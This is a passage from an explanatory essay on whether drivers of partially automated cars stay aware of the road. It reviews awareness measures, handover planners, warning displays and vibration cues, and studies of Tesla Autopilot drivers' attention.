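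Trust is an attitude towards the car, whereas awareness is knowledge of what is going on. People who trust automation tend to watch it less, so awareness often falls as trust rises. But distrust alone does not make a driver aware. A nervous driver who keeps checking the dashboard to see whether the automatic steering is still on may fail to see the ball.

### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe awareness directly, so researchers either ask drivers questions or infer it from what drivers do. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 earlier reviews, which together covered at least 477 studies, and found 38 tools. According to those reviews, researchers have used 26 of the tools with healthcare workers but only six with drivers, so much of the evidence about how well they work comes from outside cars. The main methods for drivers are these:

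| Method | What researchers do | Where they can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) | Freeze the drive without warning, hide the scene and ask questions | Simulators, and some test tracks |
| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | Ask questions while the drive continues | Simulators and test tracks; public roads only with great care |
| Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | Ask drivers afterwards to rate their own awareness | Anywhere |
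| Gaze tracking | Record where drivers look | Anywhere, but less reliably in a moving car |
| Reaction measures | Time how soon drivers brake, steer or put their hands back on the wheel | Anywhere, but with staged hazards only off public roads |

With SAGAT, the simulator might freeze just after the ball appears. The researcher would then ask what is in the road, why it is there and what will happen next, and compare the driver's answers with those of experts who know the whole scenario. SAGAT has the best support of any method. Moens and colleagues report that it detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies. Among the 64 studies that used it as intended, with random freezes and enough participants, the figure was 94%, compared with 64% for SPAM.

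These percentages count a method as successful when it confirms what the researchers expected, so they would be too high if some of the expected differences were not real. Endsley, who conducted the meta-analysis comparing SAGAT with SPAM, also invented SAGAT. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* criticizes that meta-analysis and argues that selecting only statistically significant results exaggerates effects. This criticism applies mainly to the claim that awareness scores predict performance. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate association between the two. A stronger association would be surprising, because a driver can know that a child is coming and still brake too late.

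The evidence that Moens and colleagues review does not show that people with better working memory score higher on SAGAT, although a common objection to the method is that drivers answer from memory once the scene has gone. SAGAT may miss knowledge that drivers use but cannot put into words, as when an experienced driver slows down by habit near a playground. Reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb the driver. None of 11 studies that checked for harm to performance or workload found any, but other reviewers consider the method intrusive.

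SAGAT cannot be used on a public road. Linkov and Vanžura think it could work on a test track with a remotely driven car, where the researcher can blank the operator's monitors while a safety driver takes over.

SPAM avoids the freeze by asking the driver a question during the drive. The researcher records both the answer and how long it takes, on the theory that a driver who is aware of the situation will answer quickly. But the driver may wait for a quiet moment to answer, and by then the ball and the child may both be gone. The question can also change what the driver knows, since a driver who hears "is there something in the road?" will look.

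SPAM worsened performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies, which is a serious drawback in real traffic. Daze, a system designed to reduce this burden, shows yes-or-no questions on a display beside the steering wheel. Linkov and Vanžura doubt that this solves the problem, because using a display can also reduce awareness.

SART is inexpensive and safe, but it may not measure awareness. Most studies find no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT scores, whereas SART scores rise and fall with workload and confidence. The outcome of the drive can also influence the ratings. A driver who never noticed the ball has no reason to give herself a low score if no child followed it. Endsley concludes that self-ratings measure people's confidence in their own awareness, and warns that high confidence combined with low awareness may be especially dangerous. In one study of remotely controlled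 robots, however, SART predicted performance better than SPAM did.

Gaze tracking records continuously without interrupting the driver. Its main limitation is that it captures only the first level of situation awareness, and does so imperfectly. Of ten studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation. The same gaze pattern can also have opposite meanings. Moens and colleagues describe research in which drivers whose gaze was more spread out had greater awareness, presumably because they were checking mirrors and pavements. Merat and colleagues report that gaze also spreads out as automation increases, but in that case because drivers look less at the road and more at other tasks. A tracker therefore has to record what the driver is looking at as well as how much the eyes move. Changing light makes this harder in a moving car, including for the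 cameras carmakers use to monitor drivers.

Reaction times show whether the driver did something in time, which is what matters most for safety. Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume a driver was out of the loop if the response to an impending collision is worse than in manual driving. By itself, this reasoning is nearly circular, because the late reaction is both the evidence that the driver was unaware and the thing her unawareness is supposed to explain. She might have understood the situation but needed a moment to get her foot back to the pedal. Merat and colleagues therefore also want a separate measure of whether the driver was monitoring the situation.

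The most trustworthy method therefore works only where researchers can safely stop the drive. On a real road, researchers have to rely mainly on where drivers look, what they do and what they say about themselves afterwards. All these methods can show that one group of drivers knows more than another, but nobody has established what score would count as the "sufficient" awareness Fridman asks for to control the car.

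### Whether awareness can belong to a car

SAGAT, SPAM and SART all measure awareness by questioning a person, which makes sense if awareness is in that person's head. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues instead start from the whole system of people and devices, and propose that each agent in it, human or not, has its own awareness of the situation. The agents' views of the situation may be very different as long as they are compatible, and sharing them is not always desirable.

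In the example of the ball in the street, the car's sensors may measure the ball's distance and speed far better than the driver can, while the driver knows that a child often follows a ball. Neither needs all the information the other has, but the relevant part has to pass between them in time. The designer must next work out what information the driver and car need between them.

Paul Salmon, a human factors researcher who has developed this theory with Neville Stanton, concludes that accident investigators should ask why the system failed instead of who lost awareness. He reasons that no individual can hold all the awareness a system needs, so no individual can lose it. In his experience, most such failures involve the exchange of information between people and devices.

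In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley replies that critics have misunderstood her model. She considers a display a source of awareness, but the information on it becomes awareness only when somebody takes it in. In her view, a device could have awareness only if it were an independent decision maker. She also objects that, under the distributed view, a system would have enough awareness as long as the necessary information was somewhere inside it, even if it never reached the person who had to act. Defenders of the distributed view say this misrepresents them, because they mean awareness that arises from people and devices working together, not facts stored in the system.

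Endsley's condition excludes a paper map or a speedometer, but it may not exclude a modern car. Software that predicts where a cyclist will go and steers accordingly makes its own decisions, and Gao and colleagues argue that AI systems need to form situation awareness just as their human teammates do. Her practical objection is harder to answer, because a Level 2 car whose software detects the ball doesn't protect anyone if it neither brakes nor alerts the driver.

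Although they are the leading advocates of the distributed view, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) later reasonably concluded in *State-Of-Science* that no single approach suits every problem. A researcher has to test the driver to find out whether the driver expected the child. But if the sensors detected the ball, testing the driver will not explain why no warning appeared on the dashboard.

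## What driver and car must know between them

Fridman requires driver and car to "jointly maintain sufficient situation awareness", but his paper does not say how they should divide the knowledge. "Jointly" could mean any of three things:

- Full overlap: driver and car each know everything relevant.
- Pooling: at least one of them knows each relevant fact.
- Division by role: each knows what its own part of the driving requires. Each can also tell what the other needs and is missing, early enough to pass it on.

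Here, a car "knows" something if its software has detected it and can use that information to steer, brake or inform the driver.

### A stopped van and a police officer

Suppose a car with partial automation is travelling at 100 km/h while its driver looks at the navigation screen. A van has broken down 150 metres ahead in the same lane. The car's sensors detect the van, but the driver has not noticed it.

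Suppose the same car is approaching a junction at 50 km/h. The lights are green, but a police officer in the road 60 metres ahead has raised a hand to stop the traffic. The driver understands the signal, but the car's software at best detects a pedestrian. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) takes this example from a 2012 talk by Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving project. Thrun said that the technology could not yet reliably handle a harmless plastic bag blowing across the road or a policeman signalling traffic to stop. Software has improved since then, but the officer can represent any signal that a car cannot interpret.

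Pooling is too weak a requirement, because both situations satisfy it and both can end in a crash. The car may detect the van but neither brake nor warn the driver, which is Endsley's objection to the distributed view of awareness. At the junction, the driver knows the officer wants traffic to stop but doesn't know whether the car will. An emergency stop takes about 14 metres, plus another 14 if the driver needs a second to react, so the driver can wait just over two seconds to see whether the car slows down.

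Full overlap between what the driver and the car know would prevent both crashes, but it requires too much. The driver would have to know the distance and speed of every vehicle the sensors track, which is more than anyone could take in or would need. The car would have to understand the officer, and if it understood everything its driver understands, there would be little reason to keep the driver watching.

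Division by role requires less and still prevents both crashes. If the car is responsible for braking for obstacles and does so, the driver need not have seen the van in advance. If the car cannot brake hard enough, the driver needs a warning. The car would reach the van in 5.4 seconds and needs about 55 metres to stop, so an immediate warning leaves the driver 3.4 seconds to look up, understand and start braking. At the junction, either the driver must learn that the car has missed the signal, or the car must learn what the signal means.

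This reading is still demanding, since the driver and the car each need some idea of what the other knows. Even that would not protect them against a hazard that neither has noticed.

Theories of teamwork mostly support dividing knowledge by role. Gao and colleagues summarise a 2001 model by Endsley and Jones in which each team member knows what their own role requires, and members share only the knowledge their roles have in common. Driver and car, for example, both need to know which of them is steering. Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024), in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the distributed view to a person and a car, and argue that the two sets of knowledge need not match as long as they complement each other for the goal. They add that each kind of awareness must reach a threshold, but do not say what it is.

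Endsley and Jones considered only human team members, whereas Gao and colleagues count the car as one too. In their framework, the team also allocates tasks according to what its members currently understand, so roles can change during a drive. If the car's cameras show that the driver has not looked up after the warning about the van, the car should take over braking, even if it can only reduce the force of the crash.

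### Keeping control with someone who can drive

Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, offers a formal counterpart to Fridman's requirement. In his terms, a semi-autonomous system is in a live state while it can reach its goal with a person's help, and at a dead end once it cannot. A "strong" system includes human help in its plans and always stays in a safe state, even when people respond late or make mistakes.

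A system's strength depends on a model of how people behave, and Zilberstein assumes that the person will eventually act. That is reasonable for a Mars rover, which can keep its battery charged and wait for instructions from Earth. A moving car cannot wait, so it has to ask for help early or have somewhere safe to stop. Zilberstein adds that any transfer of control must give drivers time to scan their surroundings and become aware of the situation before they have to act.

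Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, turned the idea into a planner for cars. They call a state live if whoever has control is capable of driving there, and a system strong if its best plan never leaves such states. Wray (2019), in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, sets out the full version, which has two layers. The upper layer plans the route. At each junction it chooses the next road and who should drive on it, and it tries to keep the journey short. The lower layer manages each transfer of control second by second, using these elements:

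- What the planner knows: how many seconds remain, which message it sent last, and how long ago.
- What it has to estimate: the driver's state, such as attentive or distracted.
- Evidence: imperfect readings from a sensor such as an eye tracker.
- Choices: send a message, send nothing, or give up and pull over.
- Costs: every message has a cost, because a continuous alarm works well but annoys people, while a blinking light is pleasanter and easier to miss. Giving up early costs much more. Running out of time without transferring control or pulling over costs the most.

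The planner assigns a probability to each possible state of the driver. All states start out equally likely, so with two states the driver has a 50% chance of being attentive. Suppose the eye tracker is right 75% of the time, the figure Wray uses in a related model. One reading of "attentive" raises the probability to 75%, and a second raises it to 90% if the two readings are independent and the driver's state has not changed. If the second reading is "distracted" instead, the probability falls back to 50%, and the planner may replace the light with an alarm.

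Wray proves that this system is strong. The proof depends on the penalties at the deadline, when pulling over carries none but failing to transfer control still carries the maximum. Under the best plan, the car therefore always pulls over if the driver has not responded in time. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the car can always stop safely, but a car on a motorway may have nowhere to stop except its own lane.

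The proof also assumes that the person is capable of driving on every road. The driver's state affects the chance that a transfer succeeds, but the planner treats any driver who has taken control as capable. If someone looked up from a phone and grabbed the wheel without having seen the van, the transfer would still count as successful. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models the period just after takeover, which the planner leaves out, using a simulated driver who perceives the road imperfectly and acts with a delay. A planner that included such a model could check whether the driver was ready as well as whether the driver had responded.

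Wray tested the planner on simulated routes on real road maps of ten American cities, letting the car drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. The car alone could reach its destination in three cities. A person driving alone reached it in all ten, and so did the car when a person drove on the other roads. The shared journeys were never faster than the person's own. In Boston, the car drove for 95% of the time it could, and the journey took 140 seconds, compared with 136 for the person alone. In Chicago, the car drove for 85% of the time it could, and the journey took 142 seconds, compared with 99. Wray also connected the planner to a driving simulator, but left experiments with human drivers for later.

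### Limits that are not on the map

Wray's planner starts from a map of the roads that the car cannot handle, but nobody can mark in advance a junction where a police officer will happen to be directing traffic. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes that the car keep testing its decisions in a simplified simulation of the road ahead. If a decision would lead to a situation that the car cannot handle reliably, the software looks for another one. It may then avoid the handover, or at least prepare for it sooner. However, the simulation can predict only the kinds of difficulty it represents, so it would miss the police officer unless it included officers directing traffic.

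Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) designed a system that learns its limits from experience. It keeps a model of how well it performs at different levels of autonomy, updates the model from human feedback, and weighs the burden of asking for help. This should work well for a difficult junction the car passes every day, but the system will take much longer to learn about a signal the car encounters once a year.

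The car may not need to hand over control. Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues propose in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs* that the car ask the driver only to identify what its software cannot, and use the answer to continue driving. At the junction, it could display "Is this person directing traffic?" and brake if the driver says yes. This suits that case because the driver can tell what the officer is doing and the car already controls the brakes.

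Pant and colleagues tested the idea online with 39 people, who watched a car drive along a straight road and had four seconds to identify any object the car could not. For part of the time, they also did arithmetic, which slowed their answers by 364 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of correct answers by 7%. The researchers then tried adding a question about an object the car could already identify, to draw people's attention back to the road. When this question came just before a real one, people doing arithmetic answered the real one 154 milliseconds, or 7%, faster.

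Those figures imply that drivers would answer in a little over two seconds. If the car at the junction asked its question immediately, it would still be almost 30 metres from the officer when the answer came, about twice the distance it needs for an emergency stop. The extra question would have saved about two metres. A real driver might do worse than these participants, who expected questions and had no task harder than arithmetic.

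The exchange resembles Waymo's remote assistance, and a wrong answer could mislead the car, as one did beside the school bus in Austin. The driver is better placed than a remote agent, though, with a view of the whole junction and a foot near the brake. A more basic problem is that the car asks only when its software is uncertain, so it will not ask if it confidently classifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian.

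### Showing the driver what the car has detected

Fridman tries to solve this problem by showing the driver the software's mistakes. His prototype displays the road with the lanes, vehicles and people that its networks have identified, along with how uncertain each identification is. It also combines footage from the cameras facing the road and the driver into a single estimate of risk. The estimate rises if the driver keeps glancing at a phone while steering, or if a pedestrian appears while the car is in control. A synthetic voice reports changes in risk, addressing the driver by name and in whatever tone has worked before.

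Fridman writes that showing drivers "the world as the car sees it" was the most powerful method, better than warnings or ambiguous signals about uncertainty, but he gives no measurements to support this. The argument for it is that drivers can learn from the display what the car tends to miss, while a warning only indicates that something is wrong. For example, a driver who has seen several cyclists vanish from the display at dusk may learn to watch for them at that time.

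Such a display could help with the police officer. If it labels the officer "pedestrian" and draws the car's planned path straight through the junction, the driver can tell that the car is not going to stop. But the driver has to look at the display, and in the two seconds available it may be better to brake without checking. The display would help much less with the van. A driver who has missed a van on the road could easily miss a small picture of one on the dashboard, and so needs an alert.

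An alert can also include an explanation. Gao and colleagues describe a model in which a machine should give its human partner three levels of information: what it is trying to do, why, and what the person should expect next. For the van, the message might be "Braking, vehicle stopped ahead, moving to the left lane", though in an emergency the driver may not have time for more than the first word. In later versions of the model, the car also needs information about what the driver intends. Gao and colleagues caution that this openness is not enough by itself for good teamwork.

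The right message also depends on the person's role. Kaufman and colleagues give the invented example of a nervous mother and her teenage son in a driverless taxi in the rain. A spoken assurance that the car has never crashed does not satisfy the mother, but she relaxes when a display shows the surrounding vehicles and where they will go next. Her son wants to know why the car changes lanes, but the spoken explanations give her a headache. These are passengers, who only have to trust the car. Drivers who must supervise it need to know when not to trust it, and a reassuring display makes the car more dangerous if it leads them to watch less.

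### Calling the driver when two networks disagree

A display of uncertainty is useful only if the software's uncertainty rises when it is likely to be wrong. Carmakers may also not reveal that uncertainty to anyone outside the company. "Arguing machines", the pairing of two steering systems that Fridman and colleagues tried with Tesla's Autopilot, avoids both problems by using disagreement as the warning sign. It works as follows:

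1. Autopilot steers the car. A second network examines how the view from a forward camera has changed over the past second and calculates its own steering angle.
2. The software cuts off both angles at 10 degrees to either side and rescales them to run from −1 to 1.
3. It adds up the differences between the two over one second, or 30 video frames.
4. If the total exceeds 10, it notifies the driver, who decides whether to take over.

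A total of 10 corresponds to an average disagreement of about 3.3 degrees for a full second. A lower threshold would catch more of the difficult moments but would also call the driver more often when it didn't need to.

The system's 90.4% accuracy at predicting handovers to the driver overstates how reliable its warnings would be on the road, because the researchers calculated it from equal numbers of one-second samples from periods around a handover and from the rest of the driving. In actual driving, the periods around a handover are rare. The data covered 420 hours and 6,500 handovers, or about 15.5 an hour, and each period lasted six seconds, so together they made up about 93 seconds of every hour. If the system is wrong 9.6% of the time in both kinds of driving, it would correctly flag about 84 of those seconds and wrongly flag about 337 of the other 3,507, so about four in five flagged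 seconds would be false alarms. Many of these might run together into a single alert, and some might be difficult moments that the driver chose to leave to Autopilot. Even so, drivers would probably learn to ignore a warning that was so often wrong.

The six-second periods also included one second after the driver had taken over, when a warning is no longer useful. The second network was trained to steer on recordings of Autopilot keeping its lane, so it may have learned Autopilot's mistakes along with its skills, and a mistake that both systems make cannot show up as a disagreement between them.

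The two networks might not disagree in either of the hazards described earlier, because both produce only steering angles and may steer straight towards a stopped van or a police officer when the right response is to brake. A version that also compared speeds might do better. Fridman and colleagues installed the system in a Tesla, with a large screen that showed both steering angles and a notice when the networks disagreed. The delay between camera image and display was less than 200 milliseconds. They report that the system appeared to warn the driver of difficult situations several times during a demonstration in the evening rush hour. They did not test whether the warnings helped drivers respond sooner or how often drivers looked at the screen instead of the road.

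### Cues by vibration

A vibration can inform drivers without drawing their eyes from the road, as a screen does. *Buzz Buzz*, Shivam Pandey's doctoral thesis (Rice University, 2021; published online in 2026), tests whether vibrations can keep people informed while they do something else. Pandey analysed results from 134 students who played the phone game Fruit Ninja in front of a simulated driverless journey. Half wore an armband with two small devices that vibrated in a different pattern for each of five events: a crash ahead, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. The armband group spent ten minutes learning the patterns, while the others spent the same time memorising the list of events.

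Students with the armband correctly identified 4.33 of the five events on average, compared with 3.25 for those without it. Their game scores were no worse, and most did not find the vibrations disruptive. The design of the patterns mattered, since some students confused the one for roadworks with the one for an animal, and the armband did not clearly help students identify roadworks. It was less effective at helping them anticipate what would happen next, which clearly improved only for the closed road. Pandey suggests that each detailed question had too few answers to reveal smaller effects.

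The groups were not tested under quite the same conditions. For students with the armband, the screen went blank 20 seconds before the event, so they had to rely on the vibration. For the others, it went blank one second before the car reacted, when they might already have seen the event if they had looked up. The test also partly measures whether people can remember a code they have just learned. Nobody had to take over driving, so the test does not show that knowing "animal ahead" helps a person avoid the animal.

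The most important result for shared autonomy may be that students with the armband looked up an average of 36 times during 16 minutes of driving, compared with 134 times for those without it. This is a benefit on a driverless journey, because passengers can get on with their game, but it would be alarming in a car with partial automation. The armband can only signal events that the car has detected and that its designers have given a pattern. It could warn a driver about the van, but a driver who relied on it would be less likely to see the police officer.

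A faulty signal can also leave drivers worse off than no signal. The thesis reports that in the simulator study that gave drivers 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle, those with malfunctioning haptic guidance hit it 64.7% of the time, about three times as often as those without guidance. Full automation with the same fault hit it every time, so the drivers did correct some of the car's errors.

Pandey also reviews experiments in which drivers had to take over. In one, seat vibrations alerted drivers to vehicles approaching from behind before they resumed control. These drivers reacted faster and more efficiently when they had to change lanes immediately, and they checked their mirrors more systematically after the takeover request. They used the vibrations to decide where to look, while the students with the armband relied on theirs instead of looking. Another experiment compared two kinds of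 vibration as the takeover request itself. Drivers put their hands on the wheel and began to steer sooner with a plain vibration than with one that moved to indicate a direction. Detailed information may therefore be more useful before the request than in it.

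## Whether drivers stay aware while the car drives

A partially automated car can alert its driver only to what it has detected, so it depends on the driver to watch the road for everything else. Human factors specialists have argued since the early 1980s that relying on people to monitor a machine becomes less safe as the machine improves, because they have little reason to watch one that rarely fails.

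### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic version of this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

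Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and it takes more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, whereas a driver who looks up and sees a stopped lorry ahead has a few seconds.

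Citing vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm could replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can nudge the steering wheel to pass the car's attention check while thinking about something else.

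Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. If a tyre is slowly losing air, a driver who is steering feels the car pull to one side, but automatic steering may correct the pull until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also saw an irony in the fact that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Yet carmakers sell partial automation to anyone with a driving licence.

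Mackworth found that people monitoring for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. That figure may not apply to drivers, since more happens on a road than on a control panel. But a driver can be busy watching traffic and still forget that the car might fail to brake for it.

Martens and van den Beukel (2013), in *The road to automated driving*, argue that supervising a car can be harder than driving it, because it takes more thought while giving the driver less to do. They call low arousal followed by sudden stress "the worst combination". The experiments they review had mixed results. In a test vehicle, drivers who used adaptive cruise control while doing another task noticed hazards later and kept their lane less well. In a simulator, however, drivers with the same kind of system controlled their speed and distance better, even during phone calls.

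Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over when needed, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. As with Urmson's version of the argument, the roads become more dangerous only if drivers' awareness falls fast enough to outweigh the improvement in the car.

### How a better car can make a worse team

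In 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer that was turning across its path, killing the driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot had failed to recognise the trailer, and Tesla said that Brown had not noticed it in time either, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*. A crash like this needs two misses, so the share of hazards that nobody handles is a product:

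unhandled hazards = car's misses × driver's misses when the car has missed

Some invented numbers illustrate the conundrum:

| Hazards the car misses | Share of these that the driver also misses | Unhandled hazards per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 10 |

Between the first row and the second, the car becomes ten times better, but the driver becomes twelve times more likely to miss what the car misses, so together they do slightly worse. They would break even if the driver missed 50% of what the better car misses. At 30%, the better car would be a clear improvement.

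The last row shows that the problem has a limit. At worst, a driver misses every hazard, so a car that misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 does better alone than the original car and driver did together. The danger is greatest when a car is reliable enough that its driver becomes less attentive but still needs the driver to catch the hazards it misses.

To find out where real cars fall in this table, researchers would have to measure how often drivers miss the hazards that their cars miss. Measuring general inattention would not show this, because a driver who looks away on an empty road and looks back when traffic thickens may miss very few hazards.

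### Autopilot drivers who responded every time

Fridman's best evidence that drivers can stay alert is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019), which examines 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off during ordinary driving. The researchers identified 8,729 of these as "tricky situations". Several people studied each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time. They judged the driver "functionally vigilant" in every case.

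According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the situations. In another 4.5% they reacted quickly once it had, and the remaining 4.9% fell under "other". None of the responses was slow or missing.

The data came from 21 Teslas that covered 323,384 miles, 112,427 of them on Autopilot, according to extracts from the paper posted in an owners' forum thread, *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*. That is a lot of driving to analyse by hand but very little for judging safety, because average drivers in ordinary cars would have had only about one crash over the Autopilot distance, by Urmson's figure.

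The way the researchers selected situations is a more serious problem. They looked only at moments when Autopilot was switched off, and they acknowledge that this leaves out difficult situations in which it stayed on. If a driver was reading a message when a car ahead braked, and Autopilot happened to cope, the lapse is not in the data because Autopilot stayed on. Hazards that both Autopilot and the driver missed are also absent, as with the handovers in *Arguing Machines*. The perfect score therefore doesn't cover the occasions the conundrum is about, when nobody reacts.

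The definition of vigilance is also broad, since it includes drivers' ability to choose when to use Autopilot and when to drive themselves. That skill may well prevent crashes, but it does not show that drivers will notice an unexpected failure after they have decided to trust the car.

The participants may not have been typical. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer notes that MIT recruited owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts might want to make Tesla look good. Others borrowed MIT's cars after MIT had checked their driving records and given them more training than most buyers get. Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but his objections about recruitment are sound. The objection that cameras were recording the drivers is weaker, because cameras did not keep Google's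 testers attentive.

The researchers suggest that the drivers got a perfect score because frequent problems kept them alert. Drivers dealt with a tricky situation every 9.2 miles on average, or about every nine minutes at 60 miles per hour, so they rarely had to watch for half an hour with nothing to do. The researchers write that a successful system may be one that is "far from perfect and effectively communicates its imperfections".

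This explanation agrees with Endsley's. If Autopilot's imperfections kept these drivers vigilant, drivers might be less vigilant with a better version. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) reports an estimate from Guy Mangiamele, whose firm AMCI Testing evaluates new car technology, that Tesla's present system may go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. His figure is a rough guess, and it counts errors rather than tricky situations, but it differs so much from the 2019 figure that the 2019 result is weak evidence about drivers today.

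A carmaker could not keep drivers vigilant by deliberately adding faults. Bainbridge warns that operators who see a computer fail too often stop trusting it. She cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Engineers at Volvo Cars tested drivers under nearly opposite conditions. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car in three experiments on a test track. After 30 minutes, the driver had to intervene when the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

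Reminders from the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limitations and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes. With so few drivers, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, which is worrying even at the low end.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act, presumably because the car had dealt with everything else. In terms of Endsley's levels, the failure was in anticipation rather than perception, so a camera tracking the drivers' gaze would not have detected it.

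The result should be read with some caution, because a driver might reasonably decide that a bag is not worth an emergency stop, and people on a test track may assume that the organisers would not let them get hurt. Still, this is one of the few experiments that come close to measuring the second factor in the formula, how often the driver misses what the car has missed.

The result does not prove that better cars are more dangerous. In the invented example, a car that missed 1 hazard in 1,000, with a driver who missed 28% of those, would leave 28 unhandled hazards per 100,000, compared with 50 for the worse car and its more attentive driver. The experiments are strong evidence that drivers of reliable cars miss things they are looking at, but to test the conundrum fully, researchers would have to run the same scenario with cars of different reliability.

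A newer experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), also found a gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. In a motion simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people each made four drives of about nine minutes along a city street at 30 miles per hour. They drove by day and by night, twice steering themselves and twice with hands-off automation. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car either got in their way or looked as if it might.

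In most cases, drivers looked at the hazard equally early whether or not the automation was on. But they acted later when it was on:

| Hazard | First action when driving manually | First action with automation on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
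| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres in a second. Drivers using automation were also less likely to react to a pedestrian who walked towards the road and then stopped. When they steered the car themselves, they tended to slow down or move over just in case.

Some of the delay may have come from the experiment's design rather than lost awareness. Lee and colleagues had asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, and any touch of the brake switched it off, so a driver who fully understood the situation might have waited to see whether the pedestrian would stop. Owners of real cars have a similar incentive to wait if they dislike reactivating the system. Whatever the reason for the delay, the car loses the early, gentle corrections that a person driving manually makes without much thought.

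The conditions in Leeds should have helped drivers stay alert, because the researchers told them that the car could not detect or respond to any hazard, and something happened every minute. The experiment does not show what happens after an hour in a car that usually brakes by itself.

Lee and colleagues report that simulator studies have generally found no major difference in hazard perception between manual driving and partial automation. In another team's 40-minute test, drivers pressed a button when they detected a hazard. Overall, they did about as well with automation as without it, but with automation their performance declined more during the drive, and they increasingly mistook harmless events for hazards. A short experiment could easily miss this decline.

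### Where drivers look when Autopilot is on

MIT researchers continued to study Tesla drivers on real roads after Fridman's paper, with less reassuring results. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) followed 16 owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after switching on Autopilot, the owners looked down and at the central screen more, and hands-free driving increased by 32%.

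Drivers looked away immediately, which suggests that they decided to hand over part of the watching as soon as they could. If they had looked away only after half an hour, the obvious explanation would be fatigue or boredom. Taking breaks would not stop drivers from handing over part of the watching at the start.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analyses glances around 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in uncritical highway situations. With Autopilot on, drivers' glances away from the road lasted longer than without it, and they made fewer driving-related glances, such as mirror checks. Their most frequent and longest glances were downwards or to the central screen, for reasons unrelated to driving. Of those, 22% lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 65 miles per hour to travel about 58 metres.

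However, glances at the road were about as long as in manual driving. These were calm moments, so drivers may have looked away because they judged it safe. This would fit Fridman's finding that drivers were ready for the difficult moments they saw coming. Neither study measured what drivers missed when a difficult moment came without warning.

Drivers also change with experience. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month. As the weeks passed, the drivers spent more time looking away and doing other things, but also responded faster to the car's reminders to pay attention. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them. Most of the group were men and there was no comparison group, but the change was in the direction Bainbridge would have predicted.

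Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has similarly said, in remarks Niedermeyer quotes, that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, and he blamed complacency. This is weaker evidence of complacency than it sounds, because experienced users presumably drive most of the miles.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

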